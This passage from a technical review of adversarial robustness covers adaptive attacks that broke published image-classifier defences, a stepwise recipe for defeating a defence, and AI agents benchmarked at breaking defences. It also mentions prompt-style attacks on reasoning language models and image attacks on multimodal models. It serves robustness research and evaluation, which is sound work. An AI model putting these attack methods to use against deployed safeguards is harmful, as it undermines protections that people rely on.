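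Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. Most fell to the level of an undefended or baseline model. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

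*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. People who break defences choose their targets, so this is not a random sample, but Tramèr and colleagues reported on all thirteen defences they initially chose, regardless of the result. A defence's own published evaluation is therefore weak evidence that it works. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names only adversarial training and defences with a mathematical guarantee as having withstood adaptive attacks, and finds serious limitations in both.

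### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan seemed to offer an alternative. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, feeds them together into one network, and combines predictions from each of several layers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and takes each class's third-highest result across the layers as its final score. This is meant to stop one layer's badly wrong scores from deciding the answer.

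The reported robust accuracy at 8/255 was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. As further evidence of robustness, an unlimited attack that started from a blank picture and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as attacks on robust models often do.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the attack used in the defence's original evaluation. They replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found it only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness. They then trained the defence with its published code, which gave a somewhat less robust CIFAR-10 model than the original paper's best, and built a stronger attack in stages.

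| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
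| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row shows the main flaw. CrossMax was masking the gradients, so pictures computed against a version without it fooled the full defence far more often than pictures computed against the full defence itself. The noise masked the gradients further. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures per dataset, so the final figures could be off by several percentage points, but sampling error can't account for a drop from 61.8% to 10.9%. The cat-like drawings were poor evidence of robustness, because a model can have interpretable gradients and very little robustness.

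The attackers also made a mistake. The first version of their report described a more damaging attack, but the attack ran in several stages, and its code measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original input. The total perturbation could therefore reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

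### An evaluation in order

These cases suggest a procedure for testing a defence under white-box access.

1. Write down the threat model, obtain the defence's code and reproduce its clean accuracy. The code is a better guide than the paper's description.
2. List every component between the input and the answer. Where a component has a zero, random or vanishing slope, apply the matching remedy.
3. Run a one-step attack, then projected gradient descent, and go through the warning signs.
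4. Check that a higher loss always means a more successful attack.
5. Work out which component provides the apparent robustness. Remove or simplify it, attack what remains, and try the resulting pictures on the full defence.
6. Try other searches, such as attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn, or black-box attacks where slopes are unreliable. Another option is to match the network's internal response to a picture from a different class, which often defeats detectors.
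7. Increase the steps, restarts and random samples until robust accuracy stops falling.
8. Save the altered pictures. Use a separate program to check that each is within the budget and that the original defence gets it wrong.
9. Count a picture as robust only if it survived every attack, and report the attacks that failed as well as those that worked.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector. One altered picture puts the wrong class 10 points ahead but exceeds the detector's alarm threshold by 2. Another puts the wrong class 1 point ahead and stays 1 point below the threshold. A loss that adds the two margins is 10 − 2 = 8 for the first picture and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the picture that sets off the alarm. A loss equal to the smaller margin is −2 for the first and 1 for the second,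 and it is positive only when the attack succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used losses that, like the sum, can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one, and more computing does not fix this.

With a randomised defence, the model may get a picture wrong on one run and right on the next, so the tester should attack every picture, including those the model got wrong at first. Zhang and colleagues did this and averaged the results of ten runs.

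### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack is popular because it needs no tuning. Scionis and colleagues list its four attacks:

- Auto-projected gradient descent with cross-entropy loss. This version of projected gradient descent chooses its own step sizes, cutting them when progress stalls.
- The same search with a loss called the difference-of-logits ratio. It divides the true class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.
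- Fast Adaptive Boundary, a minimum-norm attack.
- Square Attack, a random search.

The second loss still works when distillation inflates the logits. For the stop sign, it depends on the ratio (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. Logits of 400, 200 and 100 give the same ratio, so inflating them doesn't flatten the slope. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can expose some other defences that mask them. Randomness doesn't always stop AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that AutoAttack was very effective against a randomised group of models that had resisted ordinary projected gradient descent.

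A low score from AutoAttack shows that a defence fails, since the adversarial examples it finds are real, but a high score doesn't show that the defence works. AutoAttack left "Ensemble everything everywhere" with more than five times as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the adaptive attacks did, because no fixed procedure could have identified CrossMax as the part to remove. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since none of their strategies would have worked on all thirteen defences they examined.

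### Curves instead of a single budget

Even with a sound attack, testing at only one perturbation budget gives an incomplete comparison. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 10% at 12/255, while model B keeps 55% and 30% at the same budgets. A ranks first at 8/255, but a tester worried about slightly larger changes should prefer B.

Scionis and colleagues checked how often this matters by ranking published defences with AutoAttack at a range of budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved by at least two. They saw only one pair of models swap places under ℓ∞ above the standard budget, so most of the reordering under that norm probably happened at smaller budgets. The choice of norm also made a large difference. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ was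 in the bottom half under the other three norms tested.

They propose a score that doesn't depend on one budget. For each picture, they find the distance at which each model in the pool first fails, and take the largest. They then draw the curve of an imaginary model that first fails at these largest distances. A real model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary one. The score therefore depends on which models are in the pool. It also hides the difference between A and B because it averages over budgets, so a tester who knows which budgets matter should still look at the curves.

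The curves can also save computation, because more searching can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without searching further.

None of this solves gradient masking. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, their 12,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models they held back for testing, although the average difference was 0.2 points.

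### Planting mislabelled examples

An average also hides the most fragile inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to create such inputs, borrowing the idea from privacy audits. They pick training pictures that a reference model places near the border with another class and relabel them as that class. They train a new model on the altered set and check which planted labels it has learned. They then attack those pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255 to try to make the model give the original, correct label.

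In one experiment, researchers planted labels on 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and trained the model with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the test pictures that the model had classified correctly. The attack on planted pictures succeeded 91.10% of the time.

The two percentages come from the same model and budget but measure different things. The ordinary attack changes a typical test picture's label from correct to wrong, while the planted attack changes a hand-picked training picture's label from wrong back to correct, which training on thousands of correctly labelled pictures already makes more likely. The 91.10% also covers only the planted pictures whose false label the model had learned. These made up 67.40% of the planted pictures, so the attack restored the correct label for 0.674 × 0.911 = 61.4% of the full set. The result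 doesn't show that some group of real inputs fails 91% of the time.

The comparison between training methods also depends on which pictures count. MART and TRADES are later variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Planted labels learned | Restored, of those learned | Restored, of all planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61.4% |
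| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Jung and Szyller emphasise the fifth column, where TRADES looks by far the most robust. In the last column, calculated from their figures, TRADES is slightly worse than Mądry and colleagues' method.

The choice of pictures explains only part of the gap. With TRADES, when Jung and Szyller chose both the pictures and the false labels at random, the attack still restored 52% of the labels learned, compared with an ordinary success rate of 39%. But the model had learned only 18% of those labels, and they may well have belonged to pictures on which it was already uncertain. The audit still shows that a robustly trained model can have many weak spots that barely affect its average. The audit requires training a new model with the planted labels, so it tests a training method and can't be run on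 a finished model from a supplier.

### AI agents as testers

Tramèr and colleagues' doubts about automation concerned fixed procedures, but an agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and change its plan. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well agents do this. It has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 exercise versions that teachers of the subject rewrote to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its accuracy on the originals.

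The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

The first version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. When a defence's gradient wasn't useful for an attack, the agent never found the right fix. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

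The highest possible score is probably below 100%, because some defences work. Jung and Szyller's network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and no planted labels had 84% clean accuracy and 49% robust accuracy. It would count as unbroken even if the attack on it were perfect.

These scores are also old. The online table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have improved greatly since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes having agents search for attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

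*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested agents on a more routine job. The agents received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four tests, including a fast gradient sign attack and membership inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11.

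The instructions included pseudocode for every test, so the study tested whether agents can carry out an audit, not design one. The audit was also weak. Its gradient attack took a single step, and some of the tested models were collections of decision trees, which have no gradient, so the agent computed the attack on a simple surrogate instead. Two adversarially trained tree models received a perfect robustness score, but Eniolade acknowledges that the test doesn't show whether they resisted the attack or the direction computed from the surrogate was useless against them. The agents earned full marks for matching a reference solution with the same weakness. Running Square Attack or HopSkipJump directly on the tree models would be a better check.

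## Adversarial training, its gains and its costs

Most of the defences in the previous section failed once someone attacked them properly. Adversarial training has held up better, but it still leaves many inputs vulnerable, requires more computing time and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that still give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture:

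min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, each of their training steps went as follows:

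1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed. Start each picture at a random point within the budget and run seven attack steps of size 2.
3. Keep the correct labels, and compute the slopes of the loss for the parameters at the altered pictures.
4. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

If the attack raises the loss on the stop sign from 0.17 to 1.05, the update makes the network a little more likely to label that altered picture "stop". The parameters will have changed by the time the same photograph is used again, so the attack must search for a new weakness from a new random start.

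Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on altered pictures still fell steadily during training. The finished network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly.

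### What the inner attack costs

Running a picture through a network takes roughly one unit of computation. Computing the gradients for the pixels takes about one more, and computing those for the parameters takes a third. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units per picture, and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps followed by an update take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, nearly eight times the ordinary amount. Methods that also process the unaltered picture take more. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the usual amount.

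A single attack step would reduce the total to 5 units. Mądry and colleagues tried this with the fast gradient sign method and got networks that resisted that attack but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Later researchers made one-step training work much better, partly by adding random starts, but a network's robustness can still collapse without warning during training, which they call catastrophic overfitting.

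Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse in a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks. The network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In a second run, Pan saved the parameters every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack's direction had closely matched the ten-step attack's but no longer resembled it at all, and the network was in effect training on harmless noise. Testing with a weak three-step attack would have missed the problem, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

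Pan attributes this to the parameters drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. Along that direction the loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by about 70%. A running average of the parameters drifts much more slowly, so Pan tests the network on held-out pictures after every epoch and resets it to the average if robustness has dropped. The reset prevented every collapse in a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. It doesn't prevent collapse in the simplest form of one-step training, where the average drifts too. Any developer who trains with one-step attacks should test the network with an attack of ten or more steps after every epoch.

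### Balancing two kinds of error

The objective above considers only altered pictures. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two sources of error under attack: pictures that the model gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right but that lie within ε of a wrong label. Its loss has a term for each:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of confidence scores, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the altered picture's scores are from the original ones, with 0 meaning they are identical. In the stop-sign example, the scores change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, which gives a divergence of 0.54. With β = 5, the setting Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total is 0.17 + 5 × 0.54 = 2.87. A β of 0 gives ordinary training, and a higher β puts more weight on stable answers but usually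 lowers clean accuracy. TRADES isn't always more robust than Mądry and colleagues' method, and it scored slightly lower in Jung and Szyller's experiments.

### Larger networks and synthetic pictures

Robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does, because the decision boundary has to go around a box of permitted changes for each picture. This makes the boundary more complicated than one that only has to separate the pictures. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against projected gradient descent, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, although networks of the same size could learn the task from unaltered examples.

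It also needs more data, as Schmidt and colleagues predicted. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, give figures for a large adversarially trained network. On unaltered pictures it scored 99.2% on the training set and 93.3% on the test set, but under attack it scored 93.4% and 73.9%. The gap under attack is more than three times as wide. (Such gaps can also make membership inference easier, which a later section covers.)

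CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so developers use generative models to make more in the same style. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with one real picture for every seven synthetic ones. Another, trained only on synthetic pictures, beat the previous record with 71.7% robust accuracy. They also found that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures, was about one point more robust.

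### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness. Its top entry for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a network by Amini and colleagues. They took Bartoldson and colleagues' already trained network and added a filter before each activation function, the non-linear step between layers. The filter replaces any value close to its channel's training-set mean with that mean, using a threshold set in standard deviations. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2, while 2.3 passes unchanged. The idea is that attackers exploit these small variations and the classifier hardly needs them.

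Inside that band the slope is zero, as it was with the rounding defence in the previous section. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients. They report that it also helps against black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack lowers robust accuracy only slightly. But the adaptive attacks published with defences have often turned out to be too weak, so the last 1.6 points of the record are less certain than the underlying network's 73.7%.

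The table traces the rise from Mądry and colleagues to the two 2024 records. In between are a 2020 network by Gowal and colleagues and two 2023 networks, one by Zekai Wang and colleagues and one by Peng and colleagues. The 2020 figures come from *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests and reproduces some RobustBench results.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
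|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.1% | 65.9% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.3% | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

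The leaderboard has no model from after 2024, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure of 76.4% robust accuracy, with 91.9% clean accuracy. The method keeps Bartoldson and colleagues' network but replaces its final layer with one that compares each picture with an average for each class. Some of those averages come from the batch of pictures being classified and depend on hard yes-or-no assignments, which obstruct gradient attacks. To get around this, Wang attacks two stand-in models without the obstruction, then adds Square Attack. The original network scored 74.1% under this procedure, so the new layer adds 2.3 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy. CrossMax also made gradients misleading, and it lost most of its apparent robustness when outsiders attacked it, so it is too early to treat 76.4% as the new record.

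### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The ordinary models for each comparison include the best and the median on public leaderboards, the best available when the robust model appeared, and one with the same architecture. The table gives the average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. Where no ordinary result has been published for a robust model's exact architecture, Bunzel uses a similar architecture. The last column leaves those robust models out.

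| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

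Matching architectures roughly halves the gap in three of the four rows, because many robust models use older designs than the leading ordinary classifiers. The matched figure is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing a robust model instead. The matched figure may still be too low for recent models, since some were trained on millions of synthetic pictures that were not used to train their ordinary counterparts.

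The top CIFAR-10 entry scores 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinarily trained model. Nobody has published a result for its exact architecture with ordinary training. Bunzel uses a stand-in that scores 95.3% for a similar network, and against that baseline the gap would be 1.7 points.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right and every attacked picture wrong, while the top entry gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones right. The robust model makes fewer mistakes only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. If the ordinary model gets 95.3% of unaltered pictures right instead, the break-even point is about 2%. A content filter might well face that many attacks, but few other systems would. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful,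 but an error chosen by an attacker may do far more damage than an accidental one.

### Is there a limit?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and no permitted perturbation can reverse it. Each weak feature is only slightly related to the class, but together they identify it almost perfectly. An attacker can shift every weak feature just enough to make them all point to the wrong class.

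The strong feature and the weak features disagree on about 5% of ordinary inputs, and in those cases the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most one in five of these inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least four in five. Under attack, 95% of inputs look just like these disagreements, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score 95% with or without the attack.

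The proof shows that a trade-off can exist, but experiments are needed to tell whether photographs resemble its example. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that they do to some extent, since it found predictive features that small perturbations can reverse. But the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison average 93.7% clean accuracy, 6 points above the average for all 98 models. Larger networks and more data have improved clean accuracy and robustness together, so most models so far have probably been well short of any unavoidable limit.

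Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limit by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that no amount of scale removes. Even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality, their fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Their record network took more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates to as much as a billion times more computation. It also assumes current training methods and similar networks. The prediction is good evidence that scaling up the present approach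 is impractical, but weak evidence about what a better method could achieve.

To test whether people would do better, three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the record network, and got about 64% right on average. If people got all the other altered pictures right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using the answers of the three people and GPT-4, the team judged 727 pictures invalid because the attack had either produced a clear image of the wrong class or left no recognisable object.

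The match between the two 90% figures may be partly coincidence. The participants misread more than a tenth of the same pictures before any alteration, so the attack doesn't account for all of their errors. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at people might have lowered their score further. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures therefore help explain why nobody should expect 100% on this test, but not why the network does worse than people.

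### When the attack differs from the training

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' networks did as well or better at budgets below the one they were trained with, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just above it. Changing the norm can matter as much. For ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard, *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between norms. A developer who expects several kinds of attack should test each one, because a high score under ℓ∞ may be a poor guide to robustness against the others.

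Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar limit with visible changes. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The classifiers then handled patterns with new shapes, but not new colours. Six people who viewed ten classes of these pictures, with patterns of several strengths, always scored above 93%.

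The team also compared 36 existing models on patterns, noise, artistic renderings and other visible changes. Models trained on ten times as much ordinary data were fooled about 3 percentage points less often, but larger datasets usually went with larger models, so part of that gain may come from model size. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully selected collection, did best, slightly ahead of models trained on about 155 times as many pictures. None of these attacks searched for the worst change to a particular picture, so the results don't show that ordinary scaling protects against an optimised attack.

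### Models that read images

Language models that accept pictures usually rely on a separate encoder, often a version of CLIP, and much of their vulnerability comes from it. Earlier defences trained the encoder adversarially while keeping its output close to the original encoder's, so that developers could substitute it without retraining the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed that restriction in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They trained an open model, LLaVA, to work with encoders that had already had adversarial training on huge collections of captioned pictures. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about pictures was 11.7% higher on average than with the substituted encoders.

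Adversarial training of the whole model gave a further 4.3%, but only when it started from a robust encoder. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it made the model worse on both altered and unaltered pictures, so a developer can't expect to fix a vulnerable model by adding adversarial training at the end. The type of data also mattered, because encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet, which has class labels but no captions, retained much less robustness when the team mapped their output into CLIP's format.

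Malik and colleagues also found that random image transformations raised an ordinary model's robustness from almost none to about that of the robust models. The attacker in that test had the model's parameters but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who did know could average the gradient over them, as Athalye and colleagues did with the turtle. The result therefore doesn't establish robustness against an adaptive attack.

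Purification is a more elaborate way to clean the input. The defender adds random noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise) to reconstruct a natural-looking version for the classifier. The classifier doesn't need retraining and the defence isn't specific to one norm, but every prediction is slower. The many random denoising steps also make gradients hard to compute. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used attacks suited to this process and found such defences considerably less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

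### Go programs

Researchers trained adversaries that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a loop. They succeeded even though Go seems a favourable case for adversarial training, since the rules are fixed, the best programs are far stronger than any person, and they already learn by playing against an opponent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues later tried three remedies: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeatedly training a new adversary and then retraining the program against it, and using a different network architecture.

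Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new adversaries won with variations of the same loop. The inner maximum is much harder to approximate here than with images, because finding a strong attack means training a whole opponent. Each round of defence therefore includes only a few opponents. As with the coloured patterns, the programs learned to handle the examples they were trained on without overcoming the general weakness.

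### More reasoning at run time

Some language models can use more computation to reason before they answer, which might protect them without adversarial training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason under a variety of attacks. Robustness generally improved, and in many cases the share of successful attacks approached zero, though there were important exceptions.

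Nie and colleagues found no such protection against O-Attack, their transfer attack on models that read images. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and more effort did not consistently reduce the attack's success. On GPT-5.5, success rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. The round percentages suggest that the test used only about a hundred images, in which case a rise this small could be chance. The result is therefore better evidence that reasoning failed to help than that it did harm.

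The two tests differ in the models, the attacks and the measure of success. Zaremba and colleagues worked mainly with text, in tasks such as arithmetic where an attacker used instructions to try to change the answer. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that such an instruction conflicts with the user's request. O-Attack changes what the picture encoder passes on, so the model may begin reasoning from a false description with nothing to contradict it. This would also explain why an attack that failed without reasoning sometimes succeeded with it, since longer reasoning could draw more conclusions from the false description. The explanation is plausible but untested, and Zaremba and colleagues did find that longer reasoning helped somewhat in a smaller test with altered pictures. A developer who wants to rely on reasoning effort should test it against the kind of attack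 they expect.

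## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence computes a certified radius for each input and proves that no perturbation within that radius can change the model's prediction. The proof covers perturbations that no attack has found, so if it is correct, better attacks cannot lower the certified figure, though they can lower a model's measured robust accuracy. A single counterexample inside the radius would refute the guarantee. Jung and Szyller contrast this with a claim of, say, 50% robust accuracy under attack, which a single adversarial example cannot refute because the claim already allows for failures.

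Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. The model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

A linear classifier has an exact certificate. For the earlier example with 784 weights of size 0.05, changing every pixel by ε moves the score by at most 39.2 × ε. A picture that scores +0.8 therefore keeps its label if the change to each pixel is smaller than 0.8 / 39.2 = 0.02, or about 5 colour steps. Deep networks have no such simple formula. One way round this is to count how the network classifies noisy copies of the input, without analysing the network itself.

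### Randomized smoothing

Lecuyer and colleagues derived an early guarantee of this kind from the mathematics of differential privacy, which a later section covers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Their method works with any classifier:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.
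2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
4. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the label with an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes agree, p is 0.9 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

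This works because a small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change abruptly. Cohen and colleagues identified the worst case among classifiers that give a 90% vote, which has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. In that case, a perturbation of length 0.3 cuts the winning class's share of the vote to 75%, and one of length 0.64 cuts it to half. A real network may resist larger perturbations, but the vote share alone isn't enough to prove it.

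The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 1, and the 99.9% lower limit on it is 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be guaranteed is therefore about 1.9, however robust the classifier is. Ten times as many votes would raise this maximum only to about 2.2. More noise raises it faster but makes the pictures harder to classify.

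An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one colour value by up to 163 steps, but if the attacker changes all the values, each can change by much less. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the equivalent ℓ∞ guarantee is 0.64 / √150,528 = 0.00165, or 0.42 of one colour step. Certifying the usual 8 steps in this way would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 votes, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. Large pictures stay recognisable under more noise than small ones, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but they are unlikely to stay recognisable under this much.

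Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with added noise. Newer systems instead use a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Purification defences also clean pictures this way, but taking a vote across the copies makes it possible to prove robustness.

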